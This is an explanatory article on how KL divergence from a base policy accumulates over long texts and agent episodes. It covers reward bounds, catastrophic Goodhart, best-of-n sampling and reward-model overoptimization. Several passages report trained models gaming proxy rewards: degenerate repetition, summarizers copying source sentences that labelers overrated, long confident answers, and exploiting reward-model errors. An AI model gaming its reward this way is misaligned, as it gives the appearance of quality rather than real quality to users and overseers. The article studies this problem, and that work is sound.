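# How KL divergence from a base policy adds up over long sequences and episodes

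## Base policies and the KL penalty

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In language model training, it usually compares a fixed base policy with a tuned policy, which starts as a copy of the base and is trained to earn more reward. Developers reduce the reward by a penalty for this divergence, so that the model gets better at its task without becoming unrecognizable. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), this penalty is the most popular restraint on such training as of 2026, although many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. The penalty is easy to state for a single word, but its total is harder to see over a text of thousands of words or for an agent that acts for hours.

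### Policies, episodes and tokens

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In Lambert's first example, a thermostat measures the room's temperature at each step, switches the heater on or off, and gets a point if the room is within two degrees of 70°F. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, T.

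Text generation can be described this way. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at every step it gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) treats the next token as the action and the tokens so far as the state of the environment. In an OpenAI experiment reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens had to continue an excerpt from a book by 24 tokens. Each episode had a horizon of 24 and 50,257 possible actions at each step, which gives roughly 10^113 possible continuations. The probability of a continuation is the product of its 24 token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

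Much of the literature on language models instead treats the whole continuation as a single action, so the horizon is 1. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that this description and the token-by-token one lead to the same penalty, provided that later steps count as much as earlier ones. The token-by-token description makes length explicit, and it extends to agents that call tools such as a search engine. In the setup that *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses for these agents, the history includes whatever the tools return, but T counts only the tokens that the policy writes.

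### Why designers stay near the base

The reward in such training is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations that people would find positive and happy. Since no formula exists for that, they showed human labelers four continuations at a time, asked them to pick the best, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model's score then served as the reward.

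In the simplest version of the procedure, all four continuations came from the base policy, so the reward model learned to judge only the kind of text that policy writes. No human judgments constrained its scores on other text, but optimization favors any text that scores highly. A penalty on divergence from the base policy keeps the trained policy near what the paper calls "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward.

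The same paper describes a test run in which the reward was the output of a classifier that Ziegler and colleagues had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Without a KL penalty, the tuned policy continued a sentence about a woman's love for a man with "These These These sound flowed instantly", and a second sample opened with the same words. Milder failures are more common in practice. Lambert mentions chat models that learn to give long, confident answers, which score well but are no more helpful than the shorter ones. This is usually called over-optimization. As training goes on, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the quality it is meant to measure improves and then gets worse.

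A perfect reward would not remove the need for some restraint. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy which maximizes expected reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Even if that text really is the best one, a model that can write only that text is of little use. (They grant that the point is weaker for tasks like translation, where one good output may be all that anyone wants.)

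The penalty doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, because it helps only to the extent that the base policy is acceptable and the proxy reward is sound near it, and both conditions can fail. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to write summaries, with the penalty in place. The models became what they call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by wide margins, perhaps because labelers who are asked about accuracy can check for copying quickly. In another run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the model toward natural language. The model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text even when the prompt was innocent, and this was exactly the sort of text that labelers had been told to rate lowest.

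### KL divergence and its direction

Write p for the tuned policy, b for the base policy, and y for an outcome, which may be one token or a whole text. The KL divergence of the tuned policy from the base is

KL(p ‖ b) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / b(y) )

with the sum running over all outcomes. In words: draw samples from the tuned policy, ask how many times more probable each one is under the tuned policy than under the base, take the logarithm, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

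Suppose that a model must reply "yes" or "no" to some question. The base replies "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and after tuning the two replies are equally likely. Then

KL(p ‖ b) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them, so that the average runs over the base's replies, gives 0.37 nats for the same pair. Most language-model training uses KL(p ‖ b), called the reverse KL. Because it averages over the tuned policy's replies, it heavily penalizes those the base almost never gives. If the base had said "no" only once in a million times, the even split would have a KL of 6.2 nats instead of 0.51. But the KL grows only logarithmically with how rare a reply is under the base. For a reply that the tuned policy gives half the time, each further factor of ten in rarity adds only about 1.15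 nats.

The KL penalty becomes infinite if a policy gives any probability to an output whose base probability is exactly zero. In a worked example, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) compares three policies with a target distribution that rules out one invalid answer. All three policies give that answer some probability, so all three have infinite KL divergence from the target, even though one gives it much more probability than the others do.

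Dropping something that the base does adds little to KL(p ‖ b) by comparison. If the tuned policy stops saying "no" altogether, its divergence from the original 90/10 base is log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, whereas the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(b ‖ p), is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning for language models, tracks both directions during training and attributes a loss of performance to this asymmetry. The policy can collapse onto a few "shortcut" ways of answering while KL(p ‖ b) stays small, as long as the base already used them. A small KL(p ‖ b) is therefore evidence that the tuned policy has added little that is foreign to the base, but much weaker evidence that it has kept the base's variety.

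### The penalized objective and its optimum

The standard objective is expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence:

maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ b)

where the expectation is over outputs of the tuned policy. The penalty coefficient β is a price, the amount of reward that each nat costs. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, having scaled the reward so that its standard deviation across the base's own outputs was 1. At those prices a gain of one standard deviation in reward pays for 10 nats of divergence in the first case and about 33 in the second.

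This problem has an exact solution. To find it, write both terms as a single average over the tuned policy's outputs, the average of r(y) − β · log( p(y) / b(y) ). Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves

−β · log( p(y) / [ b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The quantity in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define

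q(y) = b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q). The first term does not depend on the tuned policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p and q are the same. The best policy is therefore q, which is obtained by multiplying the base probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and normalizing. Lambert works through the algebra more slowly, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole trajectory.

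In the yes/no example, suppose "no" earns a reward of 1 and "yes" earns 0. When β is about 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9, which cancels the base policy's nine-to-one odds in favor of "yes". The optimal policy is then the even split, with a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the base. Halving β raises the factor to 81, and the optimal policy outputs "no" 90% of the time. As β approaches zero, the probability of "no" approaches 1, which is the collapse that Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe.

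Two outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the base. This is why Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They also conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, but one can accept the formula without accepting that conclusion.

The formula also implies that if the base policy never solves a problem, no policy at finite KL divergence from it does either. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the optimum is then the base policy itself. This case has little practical importance for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that single tokens usually have probabilities above zero, though whole sequences can have astronomically small ones. For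 example, a text of 24 tokens with a probability of 1% each has a probability of 10^−48. A policy can still make such a text likely, but doing so incurs a large KL penalty.

The optimum also has a version for single tokens. Brown and colleagues derive it by replacing the reward with an action value, which is the total reward the policy can expect by the end if it writes this token now, minus the penalties still to come. A token can therefore gain probability because of the rewards likely to follow it, even if it brings no reward itself.

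In practice, training only approaches the optimum. Computing Z exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over 10^113 continuations. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward by drawing many continuations from the base and reweighting them by exp(r/β), which was practical only at small divergences. After two million training episodes, their policies still fell well short of the estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

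The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules, reasoning that hand-written rewards cannot be fully trusted. Ziegler and colleagues later applied it to large pretrained language models, using rewards learned from human feedback.

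They also found that two runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen total. For the happy continuations, that total was 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats per token, which is a little less than the shift from 90/10 to 50/50 in the yes/no example. Because the divergences at successive steps add up, a text of 2,400 tokens at the same rate would be 1,000 nats from the base. The two cases would look equally close to the base to anyone who checked one token at a time.

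## The chain rule: how per-step divergences add up

Divergences add because probabilities multiply, and the logarithm in KL divergence turns a product into a sum. If the steps are independent, like repeated tosses of a coin, the divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the divergences at each step. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this additivity a key advantage of KL divergence. But each token depends on those before it, and an agent's next action also depends on what its environment has done. The chain rule extends the sum to these cases.

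### Deriving the sum

Take an agent that acts for T steps. Its history before step t, written h_t, consists of the starting situation (for a language model, the prompt) and every action and response so far. The agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment then produces a response o_t, which might be a search result or a user's reply. Write e for the environment's probabilities and s for the starting situation. Under the tuned policy p, the probability of an episode is

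P_p(episode) = e(s) · p(a_1 | h_1) · e(o_1 | h_1, a_1) · … · p(a_T | h_T) · e(o_T | h_T, a_T).

For the base policy b, replace each p on the right with b and leave the rest alone. Now divide the first product by the second. Every environment term appears once above the line and once below it, with the same value, so all of them cancel. Only the action terms remain, and the logarithm of the ratio is

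log( P_p / P_b ) = Σ log( p(a_t | h_t) / b(a_t | h_t) )

with the sum running over the steps t = 1 to T.

The total divergence is the average of this quantity over episodes from the tuned policy. An average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each step can be treated separately. The term for step t involves only the history and the action at that step, so whatever happens later has no effect on its average. Hold the history fixed and average over the tuned policy's actions. By definition, the result is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-action distributions at that history. Averaging over histories then gives the chain rule:

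KL(P_p ‖ P_b) = Σ E[ KL( p(· | h_t) ‖ b(· | h_t) ) ]

where the expectation E is over histories that the tuned policy produces. The total divergence is the sum of the expected per-step divergences. This is an exact equality, and it doesn't require the two policies to be close.

The same proof appears in several fields. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) gives it for control problems, where e describes how a physical system moves, and notes that the dynamics and the distribution of initial states cancel. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) give it for conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. There, one action is a complete reply by the model, and the other party's next message is part of the environment.

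Adding up a conversation's divergence token by token gives the same total as adding it up reply by reply, because a reply's divergence is a sum over its tokens. The per-step figure, however, depends on whether a step is a token or a reply. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is 3 nats per reply for 300-token replies.

The e terms cancel only if the environment responds to a given history in the same way whichever policy produced it. If the base policy had used last year's search engine and the tuned policy used this year's, the e terms would differ and some of the divergence would come from the change in search engine.

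The environment drops out of the ratio, but it also affects the average because it influences which histories occur. For example, a customer-service model's tuned version might differ from its base only with angry customers, by 2 nats per conversation. If one customer in a hundred is angry, the total divergence is 0.02 nats. On a complaints line where every customer is angry, the total for the same two policies is 2 nats. A total measured in one setting therefore may not hold in another.

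### A two-step example

Suppose that a policy chooses between A and B twice. The base policy gives each option a probability of 0.5 both times. The tuned policy's first choice is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, which costs

0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The policy's second choice depends on its first. After A, it returns to even odds, like the base. After B, it again splits 0.9 to 0.1, a divergence of 0.368 nats, but it chooses B first only one time in ten. The second step therefore adds 0.1 × 0.368 ≈ 0.037 nats, and the total is 0.405 nats.

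A direct calculation over whole episodes confirms this:

| Episode | Base probability | Tuned probability | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.265 |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.265 |
| B, A | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.092 |
| B, B | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.032 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.405 |

(The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) Individual episodes can contribute negative amounts because the tuned policy makes some of them less likely than the base policy does.

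If the second difference came after A instead of B, it would add 0.9 × 0.368 ≈ 0.331 nats, for a total of 0.699. The policies would still differ by the same amount at the same number of histories, but the second difference would be at a history the tuned policy usually reaches. The total weights the divergence at each history by how often the tuned policy reaches it.

So the total depends on which policy generated the histories. If the histories in the original example came from the base policy, which chooses B half the time, the same per-step figures would add up to 0.368 + 0.184 = 0.552 nats, which is not the total divergence in either direction. For KL(b ‖ p), the histories do come from the base policy, but the per-step figures are also different, at 0.511 nats each, and the total is 0.766 nats. In general, the histories come from the policy named first in the KL.

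*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that no limit on the total divergence can limit the divergence at every history. The paper compares the policy that generates training texts with the policy being trained, which in practice differ slightly, partly because they run on different software. Suppose the two differ by 1 nat at a single history, which occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. The total is then p nats, which can be arbitrarily small while the divergence at that history stays at 1. For instance, 20 nats of divergence on a prompt that turns up once in a million conversations would add 0.00002 nats to the total.

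### Growth with length

When the expected divergence is the same at every step, the total is simply that figure times the number of steps.

| Length in tokens | 0.0001 nats per token | 0.001 nats per token | 0.01 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A coin that lands heads 57% of the time has a divergence of about 0.01 nats from a fair one. Few people would notice the difference in a handful of tosses. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 nats over 200 tokens and 10,000 nats over a million, which is enough to permit almost any change in behaviour. Keeping the total to 2 nats over a million tokens would require an average of two millionths of a nat per token, equivalent to a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time.

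These figures assume a constant rate, which real policies may not have. Often we know only that the divergence is at most ε at every history, and the chain rule then guarantees only that the total is at most Tε. Li and colleagues illustrate their results with a cap of 0.0001 nats per token and a text of 4,096 tokens, so Tε is 0.41 nats. In the same illustration, they assume a total of 0.01 nats, about a fortieth of that bound. Such a gap is plausible, since the Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found almost no divergence at most token positions in models trained for reasoning.

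No step has a negative divergence, so the total can't fall as a text gets longer, but it can stop growing. For example, a tuned policy might always answer in French, while the base does so one time in a thousand. If their probabilities match after that choice, the total is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, whether the reply is one line or a novel. The total keeps growing only if the policies keep differing at histories that the tuned policy reaches.

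Most texts also vary in length. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, handle this by keeping the sum inside the expectation. They add up the per-token divergences along each text until it ends, then average these sums over texts from the tuned policy. At a constant 0.01 nats per token, the total is 0.01 times the average length. If half the texts have 100 tokens and half have 1,900, the average is 1,000 tokens and the total is 10 nats, nearly all of it from the long texts. Because the average is over the tuned policy's own texts, training that makes answers longer raises the total even if the divergence per token stays the same.

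Two policies can also diverge in when they stop. A language model ends a text by producing a special token, so the per-token divergences already include this difference. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) computes it separately. At each step, it takes the KL divergence between the two policies' probabilities of stopping now and weights it by the probability that the episode is still running. The sum over all steps is the KL divergence between the two distributions of episode length.

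That divergence can be small. Suppose the base stops with probability 1/200 at every token and the tuned policy with probability 1/400, so that its texts are twice as long on average. The stopping decision then contributes about 0.00077 nats per token, or 0.31 nats over an average text of 400 tokens. Doubling the average length therefore adds less divergence than the first choice between A and B in the example above. But if the policies also differ by 0.01 nats per token in what they write, the extra 200 tokens add another 2 nats.

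### How other measures combine

Two common alternatives to KL, total variation and chi-squared, don't add up like this. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any one event, so it runs from 0 to 1. Chi-squared is the average of (p/b − 1)² over samples from the base, and it has no upper limit. Like KL, both are f-divergences, which average a convex function of the probability ratio.

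Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, asked which members of this family have a composition rule at all. In other words, for two independent steps, when do the divergences d₁ and d₂ of the single steps determine the divergence of the pair? They proved that any such rule must have the form

d₁ + d₂ + γ · d₁ · d₂

for some constant γ. With γ = 0 the divergences add, and the only f-divergences for which this happens are KL in either direction and weighted sums of the two. The others that have a rule are the power divergences, a group that includes chi-squared and the squared Hellinger distance.

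For chi-squared, γ is 1, and adding 1 to each side of the rule gives 1 + chi-squared = (1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) for the pair. So 1 + chi-squared multiplies from step to step. At 0.01 per step, it reaches 1.01^1,000 after 1,000 independent steps, which makes chi-squared about 21,000. Over the same steps, log(1 + chi-squared) again grows linearly, to about 10.

Total variation has no composition rule, because its value for a single step doesn't determine its value over several. For example, the total variation between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1 for one toss and 0.11 for two. Between a coin that always lands heads and one that does so 90% of the time, it is also 0.1 for one toss, but 0.19 for two.

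Adding up the total variation at each step gives an upper bound on the total variation between whole texts, even if the steps are dependent. Li and colleagues prove by induction that if the total variation at each step is at most ε, the total over T steps is at most Tε. One way to see this is to run both policies with shared random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. While their histories match, they choose different actions at each step with probability at most ε, so the probability that they have differed by step T is at most Tε. The bound is uninformative once Tε reaches 1, because total variation can't exceed 1.

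The next table gives all three measures for one pair of policies. The base policy tosses a fair coin at every step, and the tuned policy tosses one that lands heads 55% of the time.

| Tosses | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Total variation | Upper bound on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 21,000 | 0.89 | 1 |

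After 1,000 tosses, total variation is close to its maximum and can barely increase further, while KL keeps rising by the same 0.005 nats per toss. Chi-squared rises fastest because it squares the probability ratio, so a few sequences that are far more likely under the tuned policy dominate it.

A reported figure of "0.01 per token" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which divergence was measured. The Qwen Pilot Team, for example, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. It is not among the f-divergences for which Cruz and colleagues found a composition rule. Its per-token values do not add up to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole texts, which also never exceeds 0.69 nats, however long the texts are.

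## What a given total divergence permits

The total divergence limits how likely the tuned policy can make an event that is rare under the base policy, such as an agent deleting a file without asking. Sequence length affects this limit only by changing the total, so a total of 10 nats permits the same change in an event's probability whether it accumulates over 24 tokens or 24,000.

### How likely a rare event can become

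Sort all possible texts into those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't. Let p be the base policy's probability of the event and q the tuned policy's. (From here on, p and q are these two numbers, not policies.) The chain rule, which splits a text's divergence into steps, also splits it into a divergence over which group the text falls in and an average divergence within the groups. The second part is never negative, so the first can't exceed the total, D:

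q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that throwing away detail about outcomes never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. Here we throw away everything about a text except whether the event happened.

Some policy always reaches this limit. It makes the event happen with probability q, and given whether the event happens, its outputs have the same distribution as the base policy's. Its divergence within each case is zero, so the whole total comes from changing the event's probability. Setting q to 1 gives log(1/p), the least divergence needed to make the event certain. One way to build that policy is to sample from the base policy until the event occurs.

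The table gives the highest probability that each total allows.

| Base probability | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 2 nats | 10 nats | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 58% | 100% | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 39% | 100% | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 18% | 76% | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 11% | 52% | 20.7 nats |

If an event has probability p of one in a million under the base policy, a total divergence D of 2 nats allows it to happen up to 18% of the time, and 13.8 nats can make it certain. Rarity under the base policy gives little protection, because the permitted probability falls roughly as D/log(1/p). With 2 nats, a one-in-a-billion event can still happen up to 11% of the time.

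At 0.01 nats per token, a text of 10,000 tokens reaches a total divergence of 100 nats. With that total, a policy can make an event certain even if its probability under the base policy is only e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. For example, the policy could always produce a chosen passage of 21 tokens, even if the base policy gives each of them a probability of only 1%.

We can also set a limit on an event's probability and calculate the total divergence that guarantees it. To guarantee that an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy stays below one in a thousand, the total must stay under about 0.006 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0000006 nats per token, far less than in any of the earlier examples.

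These are worst cases over all policies with a given total divergence. Training for reward moves probability toward texts that score well. If an event doesn't affect the reward, there is no particular reason to expect training to make it as likely as the total allows. The limit matters most for events that are rewarded by mistake.

### How much reward a total can buy

The same kind of argument limits the average reward. The solution of the penalized objective showed that no policy can score more than β · log Z on it, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(reward/β). This holds for every positive β, including values that nobody used in training. Measure reward relative to the base policy's average, and the gain from tuning satisfies

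gain ≤ βD + β · log E[exp(reward/β)]

where the expectation is over the base policy's texts.

The last term depends on how often the base policy produces very high rewards. Suppose that the reward is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that its extremes are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, E[exp(t · reward)] is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. With t = 1/β, the bound becomes βD + σ²/(2β). It is smallest when β = σ/√(2D), which gives

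gain ≤ σ√(2D).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved this bound and pointed out that no training algorithm can beat it. With 2 nats of divergence, the average reward can rise by at most 2 standard deviations, with 10 nats by 4.5, and with 100 nats by 14.

If the reward is exactly normal under the base policy, the optimal policy attains the bound. For other rewards it usually gains less. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) showed that the exact gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the earlier yes/no example, β was 0.455 and the two divergences were 0.51 and 0.37 nats, so the gain is 0.455 × 0.88 = 0.40. This matches the direct calculation, since "no" earned a reward of 1 and its probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The square-root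 bound is 0.51, using σ = 0.5, which is valid for any reward between 0 and 1.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each divergence for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) gained substantially less reward than this optimum at every divergence tested.

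For long texts, the bound's effect depends on how the reward grows with length. Suppose the reward is a sum of independent contributions from m tokens, each with standard deviation s. Then σ is s√m, and at δ nats per token D is mδ, so the bound is m · s√(2δ). The gain in average reward can therefore grow in proportion to length. The base policy's standard deviation grows only as √m, so the gain can also grow when measured in those standard deviations. At 0.01 nats per token, the average text of 1,000 tokens can score 4.5 standard deviations above the base policy's average, and the average text of 10,000 tokens can score 14 above it.

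### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

The square-root bound fails if extreme rewards are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as you like while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like.

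The construction changes the base policy's output only rarely. It takes the texts whose reward exceeds some high level t and raises their combined probability to c/t. Because each text's reward exceeds t, this adds at least about c to the average reward. By the event-probability formula, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the base probability of exceeding t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

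For example, suppose that the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and we want to raise the average reward by 10. If the tuned policy does this with texts whose reward exceeds 1,000, it must produce them 1% of the time, which requires a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it uses texts whose reward exceeds a million, it must produce them once in 100,000 texts, and the required divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. If the reward were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, exceeding 1,000 in 1% of texts would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

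The result also applies to policies that write token by token, because the per-token divergences add up to the divergence over whole texts. If the quality the designers want is light-tailed but the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward under a tight limit on total divergence while its true quality is no better than the base's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

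Whether it happens in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base policy, but its probability under the base policy was about e^−1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so rarer ones with more extreme scores may exist.

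The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training is more likely to end at a large divergence than at one near zero. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but it has a drawback when the true goal is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passed the limit.

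Light-tailed reward errors don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but they doubt that real errors are independent. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length.

### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling gives a more concrete picture of a nat. The base policy generates n texts, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This procedure involves no training, but it is itself a policy with its own divergence from the base.

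The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy is at most log n. Best-of-n can return a given text only if that text is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times the text's base probability. The ratio of a text's probability under best-of-n to its base probability is therefore at most n, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio.

A slightly longer argument gives a tighter figure. Rank each text by the share of the base policy's texts that score below it. If there are no ties, the ranks of the base's texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. Selection depends on nothing but rank, so the divergence between these two distributions is the whole divergence:

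∫ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The best of 2 texts costs 0.19 nats, the best of 19 about 2, the best of 1,000 about 5.9 and the best of 60,000 about 10. Length appears nowhere in the argument, so these figures are the same for sentences and novels.

Many papers treated the formula for best-of-n divergence as an equality, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The gap can be large when many texts tie for the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if a one-in-a-million event happens and 0 otherwise. The best of 60,000 texts then contains the event about 5.8% of the time and otherwise looks like the base, so the true divergence is 0.58 nats, while the formula gives 10.

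Comparing a total of 10 nats to picking the best of 60,000 texts understates how much more likely a rare event can become. Picking from 60,000 texts can raise an event's probability at most 60,000-fold, which would bring a one-in-a-million event to 6%. A tuned policy with a total of 10 nats can raise it to 76%, because KL limits only the average log ratio, and individual ratios can be much larger.

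The comparison with best-of-N works better for typical behaviour. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified setting in which every token is drawn independently from the same distribution and the reward is a sum over tokens. It compares the best policy within δ nats per token of the base policy, or mδ nats over m tokens, with best-of-N where N = exp(mδ).

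The best policy shifts every token's distribution in the same way, toward higher-scoring tokens. A text drawn from the base policy has the shifted token frequencies with probability roughly exp(−mδ), so about exp(mδ) draws should turn up one such text. Yang and colleagues proved that as m grows, the token frequencies of the best-of-N text converge to the shifted distribution, and its reward per token converges to that of the best policy.

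At 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens corresponds to choosing the best of e^10, or about 22,000, samples. The tighter formula gives 60,000 for the same 10 nats, but the two formulas differ by only one nat, which is negligible for long texts. Each further 100 tokens multiplies the number of samples by e, and doubling the length squares it. At 10,000 tokens, the number is about 3 × 10^43. Nobody could draw that many samples, but a tuned policy can reach the same degree of selection in a single text.

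The theorem shows that the KL divergence between the two methods, divided by m, goes to zero. This does not prove that the methods are the same, because the undivided divergence could still grow, for instance in proportion to √m. Yang and colleagues only conjecture that the two methods behave alike on atypical texts.

In real text, each token depends on earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the reward is a sum of local terms, each depending on two neighbouring contexts. With exp(mδ) samples, the per-token divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy again goes to zero.

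A language model with a finite context window fits the first assumption, at least formally. The second is harder to accept because a reward for getting the final answer right isn't local in this sense, though a penalty for repeated phrases is. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to work out how long a text must be before the approximation is good. Balasundaram and Rameshwar did find the condition for the two methods to agree exactly for a single step, which is that the logarithm of the share of base outputs scoring below a given reward increases linearly with that reward, up to a maximum reward. A finite vocabulary can't meet this condition, though in one example the gap between the methods shrinks with the square of the vocabulary size.

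Experiments on real models support the comparison for moderate totals. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that, in both tasks they studied, best-of-n came close to the best reward possible for each divergence they tested, with n up to 10,000.

### When more divergence makes things worse

All these limits concern the reward used in selection or training, which is usually a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as divergence grows. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgments, which were too expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of texts, then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

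The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β · log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The first term matches the square-root growth of the reward bound, and the second reflects the growing exploitation of the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores held up for longer.

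Two of the findings are reasons not to treat a number of nats as a measure of safety. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and before that score began to fall, so a total that is safe for one method may be harmful or needlessly strict for another. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have, but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this second result might depend on their training settings.

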